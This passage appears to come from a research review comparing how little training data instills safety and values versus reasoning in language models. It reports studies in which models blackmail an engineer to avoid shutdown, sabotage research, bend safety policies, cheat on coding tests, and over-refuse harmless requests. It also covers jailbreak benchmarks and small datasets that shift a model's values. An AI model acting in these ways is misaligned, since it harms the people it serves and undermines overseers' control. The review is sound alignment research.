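| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On average, safety scores rose by 40 points and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. The safety improvement held up on WildJailbreak, which tests models with disguised harmful requests. The largest model's score there rose from 58.4% to 93.6%. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, three of the five models solved two fewer problems, one solved the same number and one solved one more. These changes are well within the noise for a test of that size.

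More data of ordinary quality helped little. SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset, has 40,000 examples. Training on a random thousand of them raised the 7B model's safety score from 45.4% to 67.1%, and training on all 40,000 raised it only to 70.6%. Training on STAR-1's thousand examples raised it to 93.3%. So for refusals, as for AIME24's medium problems, most of the gain comes from the first thousand examples, and the kind of example matters more than the number.

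Wang and colleagues also tested for needless refusals with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Two of the models trained on STAR-1 properly answered only 68.9% of these requests. The team then added up to 915 harmless requests, worded like the harmful ones, to the training data. This raised the figure to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 94.0% to 90.3%. The models had learned to treat a certain kind of request with caution, but even with nearly twice the data they could not reliably distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only looked dangerous.

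### What reasoning training had done to safety

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training had caused the low safety scores in the "before" column. They asked two models, s1.1 and LIMO, 1,000 harmful questions each and had a moderation model judge the answers. They then trained each model on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. One set paired harmful questions with the same short thought and a flat refusal. The other, from SafeChain, had long reasoning before each response.

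| Stage | s1.1, harmful answers | s1.1, GPQA | LIMO, harmful answers | LIMO, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 58.6% | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| Then 1,000 short refusals | 0.8% | 35.4% | 1.2% | 34.9% |
| Or 1,000 SafeChain examples | 30.8% | 51.5% | 30.5% | 41.4% |

The thousand worked solutions in s1.1's training set cover mathematics, science and puzzles, yet training on them more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, possibly because they train a model to keep working on any question until it has an answer. One test question asks for "the f word" in Spanish, and s1.1 reasoned for more than 700 words until it found one. As this example shows, some of the answers counted as harmful are fairly mild. LIMO's 817 solutions did much less damage. Huang and colleagues note that the models with higher reasoning scores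 also gave more harmful answers, but they compared only three models.

The thousand short refusals removed almost all the harmful answers but also undid everything s1.1 had gained in reasoning. Its score fell from 40.0% to 13.3% on AIME24, below the 16.7% of the model it was fine-tuned from, and from 91.6% to 48.8% on MATH500. (Huang and colleagues score s1.1 lower than other teams do, so their figures are best compared with one another.) Fine-tuning on a thousand worked solutions had earlier undone much of Alibaba's safety training. If values take little data to instill in this sense, then both values and reasoning skill also take little data to remove.

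Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as J(θ₀) − J(θ), or zero if that is negative, where J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) is its performance afterwards. Averaged over AIME24, MATH500 and GPQA, s1.1's tax was 30.9 points with the short refusals and 7.1 with the SafeChain examples. The tax was zero for the largest model in the STAR-1 experiment.

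It is unclear why safety training reduces reasoning ability much more in some experiments than in others. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as the STAR-1 team's, so each update changed the model more. The short refusals may also have taught s1.1 to think briefly about everything, which would make it much worse at mathematics. Training on SafeChain, whose responses come from a model distilled from R1, lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model by only one point, and Huang and colleagues suggest that examples do less harm when they resemble the model's own way of reasoning. But s1.1 had also learned from R1, and it lost seven points.

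Later research has not settled the matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that shorter safety traces can give a better trade-off, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of the short refusals. It also describes attempts to avoid the tax, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* proposes a short round of fine-tuning followed by RL. The loss ranges from zero to 31 points for the same number of examples, so the tax looks more like a result of the training method than a fixed effect of making a model safe.

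### Training on the test, and training on advice

Refusing harmful requests is only one part of good behavior. A model with good values should also avoid causing harm when nobody has asked it to but its own task gives it a reason to. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes failed to do this. Some models that were given a goal and access to a fictional company's email blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

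Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, designed to give it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the right action | about 30 million | 15% |
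| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The team first generated scenarios much like those in the test. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up the chance to misbehave cut misbehavior by only seven points. The team then had the model write its responses under extra instructions, such as to care about honesty and to work openly within the rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant acted the same way, but its responses now tended to discuss why the action was right. This change accounted for most of the improvement. The result resembles that of the experiment in which fine-tuning on finished solutions, with the steps leading to them deleted, made a model worse at mathematics.

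In the last dataset, the user faces a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant offers careful advice. The model takes no action and uses no tools, so these conversations look quite unlike the test. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from scenarios similar to the test.

They also did better on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehavior. The similar scenarios had improved the test scores without reducing misbehavior on the audit. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can hide a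 problem without solving it.

Three million tokens is less than the 4.7 million in s1K, so this is the closest values result to s1's, and it has a similar explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, guided by parts of Anthropic's constitution (a statement of how Claude should behave and why). A model that can write good advice when prompted already has a good deal of knowledge about acting well, so the training probably brought out an ability more than it created one.

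The three-million-token count also leaves out a lot of the work that went into making the data. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. When the team skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%, hardly better than with no training. The team also tried many versions of its datasets, and calls this one of the most important parts of the work. The test score may therefore be low partly because the team chose a version that happened to suit the test, so the audit is stronger evidence.

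### Documents, stories and what comes before fine-tuning

Kutasov and colleagues also continued pretraining on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and synthetic stories in which an AI behaves well, then fine-tuned briefly on general conversations. They suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. With a large, carefully made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

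The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them, or 30 million tokens, to the documents cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through a later round of RL. But a model that still blackmails in one case out of five is far from safe, and the team found signs that models had not fully internalized the training. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

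Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show why the earlier stage matters so much. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents explaining a different set of values. One set of documents attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a concern for affordability, and the other attributed the same preferences to a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

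The conversations about cheese fit either value, or no value beyond a taste for cheese. The same problem affects any set of demonstrations of good behavior. A model trained on a thousand examples of refusing to blackmail someone could be learning to respect people, to obey company rules or to avoid the word "affair", and the examples may not determine which. A model can also learn a wrong general rule from worked solutions in mathematics, but that rule will soon produce wrong answers that anyone can check.

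Li and colleagues then tried the method on tests in which an agent discovers that its company may replace it. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgment, and the fine-tuning data were simple one-turn conversations. Training on both reduced misbehavior from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B, from the same model family as the starting model for s1 and LIMO, and from 54% to 7% in the newer Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, lowered it only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

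The number of fine-tuning examples also varied, from 1,250 to 80,000. After training on the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same level of misbehavior as without them. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer with plain conversations and 10 times fewer with conversations that included reasoning. With enough conversations that included reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B got close to zero misbehavior even without the documents.

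This is very close to the LIMO hypothesis, with values in place of mathematics. A few demonstrations can have a large effect if earlier training has supplied what they draw on. The documents came to 41 million tokens, almost nine times the size of s1K, so here too, a developer who counts only the demonstrations would greatly underestimate how much training data it took to instill the value.

Explaining the reasons for rules also made models less likely to misuse them. After training on a document that only stated rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons reduced this to 2%, while a document of the same length that instead added more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 0% and 2%, in the same order.

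### Rewarding good behavior

Most of these experiments used imitation. OpenAI has shown that RL can also spread good behavior well beyond the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They had a model generate difficult conversations in twelve fields that called for these traits, each with its own criteria for a good response. These conversations replaced 5% of an ordinary RL run, and the team compared the result with a run of the same size without them.

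The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and the average change across all 53 was a gain of 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, a model trained with ordinary RL behaved honestly 13.6% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the health-trained model.

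Rewarding the traits improved seven of the ten evaluations the team checked. When the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten improved significantly. For RL, then, much of the effect comes from the scoring criteria, which a count of examples leaves out.

There was no safety tax either. The new model scored 4.7 points higher on GPQA and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test. It refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday conversations instead of 1.5%, but it also did better on questions neither model refused.

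These results are encouraging about how widely values generalize, but they provide little evidence about how few examples are needed to instill them. Jagadeesh and colleagues give the size of their dataset as a share of a training run, and 5% of a large company's RL run could be far more than a thousand examples. They also point out that evaluations of deception, cheating and truthfulness may all depend on one underlying tendency towards honesty. If so, the tests are closer to the training data than they look, though a single tendency that governs so much behavior would also be convenient for training.

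Short training runs can also reduce some specific failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods substantially reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer conversations and to larger models. As with s1, the final run used little compute, but the search for it used much more. The agents could search efficiently only because public benchmarks for these failures already existed.

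Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, published seven months earlier, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious kind of training failed to generalize. But Lindsey's remark suggests that the better methods in that paper have not eliminated the problem.

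### Fifty examples of the wrong thing

Small datasets can also change a model's values when nobody intends it. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began behaving badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) recounts how other teams have since reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tests. The effect also appears in other model families and in reasoning models.

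Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how far such damage spreads. They fine-tuned a model to give bad medical advice and tested it on subjects other than health. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.46, a larger drop than on either of two health tests. A model that had first gone through RL for beneficial traits lost only 0.07. The comparison model had no such round of RL, so a long round of ordinary RL might protect a model just as well.

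The training data in these cases were plainly bad. Graham and colleagues asked whether harmless-looking data could have a similar effect, and used far fewer examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers in dry academic prose that leaned either right or left. The answers were defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation. The models' views shifted in the same direction as the answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, produced almost no change.

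The more practical datasets were smaller still. One had 62 questions about business and finance, and it produced about three-quarters of the shift that the 200 economics questions had. Another had 50 questions about workplace policy, with answers in the style of a human resources consultant, and it moved the model left by 90% as much as the left-leaning economics set. With one exception, scores on grade-school mathematics stayed within a point of the original. (The exception was a set of false claims about food safety, which cost 16 points.)

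The team asked the models eight neutral questions about what they thought of various groups of people. The original model never gave an extreme answer. The right-leaning economics model gave one 28% of the time, and a model trained on 100 conversations about music in the voice of a conservative country music fan gave one 51% of the time.

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then takes on that identity. Some of their evidence fits this. A model trained in the voice of a classical music snob moved right on some topics and left on others, as a real snob might. But the right-leaning economics model's score on a test of hard-left views also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31, which looks more like a general loosening of restraint than a consistent ideology. Models trained on right-leaning data also became more likely to choose "right"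 when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, so some of the spread may be word association.

The effect was weaker in Gemma 3, an open Google model that the team fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter. The right-leaning economics data shifted it only about a fifth as much as GPT-4.1, and the left-leaning data about half as much. On an outside survey of political opinions, scores moved by only a few hundredths. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one.

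Still, fifty examples, a twentieth of what s1 used, changed a model's opinions on subjects the examples never mentioned. This is perhaps the best evidence that a model's values can be changed with little data. It is much weaker evidence that developers can instill the values they want with so little data, because none of these datasets had to make a model hold one position without changing its others. If training a workplace assistant also made it politically partisan, the developer would not consider the training a success. Because so few examples can shift a model's values, any value a developer instills also has to survive later fine-tuning.

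### How far each side carries over

Skills and values both generalize beyond the training examples. Training on LIMO's problems raised scores on Chinese exams, and a thousand calculus traces taught a model to solve contest problems that need no calculus. Training Claude on advice about dilemmas improved how it acted as an agent, and rewarding good conduct in conversations about health reduced cheating in coding. In each case, the examples showed how to reach a good answer as well as the answer itself, and the starting model was already capable from extensive earlier training.

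In mathematics, Sun and colleagues found that training examples resembling the test were hardly better than random problems. For values, scenarios modelled on the blackmail test did improve the test score, but the improvement was misleading because the wider audit results didn't change. The values result comes from one comparison on one company's models, and the advice data differed from the scenarios in more than their resemblance to the test.

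Gaps in mathematical skill are also easier to detect than gaps in values. When the model lacks the skill to solve a problem, as on AIME24's hardest tier or on graduate-level questions, it gets the answer wrong and its score drops. A value that fails to generalize may go unnoticed until someone tests the right situation. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which even their best model would act harmfully. So the tests of values probably overstate how far values generalize, by an unknown amount.

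No published experiment seems to directly compare small values datasets with reasoning datasets of the same size. Huang and colleagues come closest. They gave s1.1 and LIMO about as many safety examples as reasoning examples, but measured only whether the models refused harmful questions. Nobody appears to have tested those models on the blackmail scenarios. Li and colleagues used such scenarios to test a model from the same family, trained on as few as 1,250 examples, but they did not train it on an equal amount of mathematics for comparison. Sun and colleagues sorted AIME problems into tiers and showed where a thousand examples stop helping. No such tiers exist for honesty or restraint, so it is not yet possible to say which tier of good behavior a thousand examples can reach.
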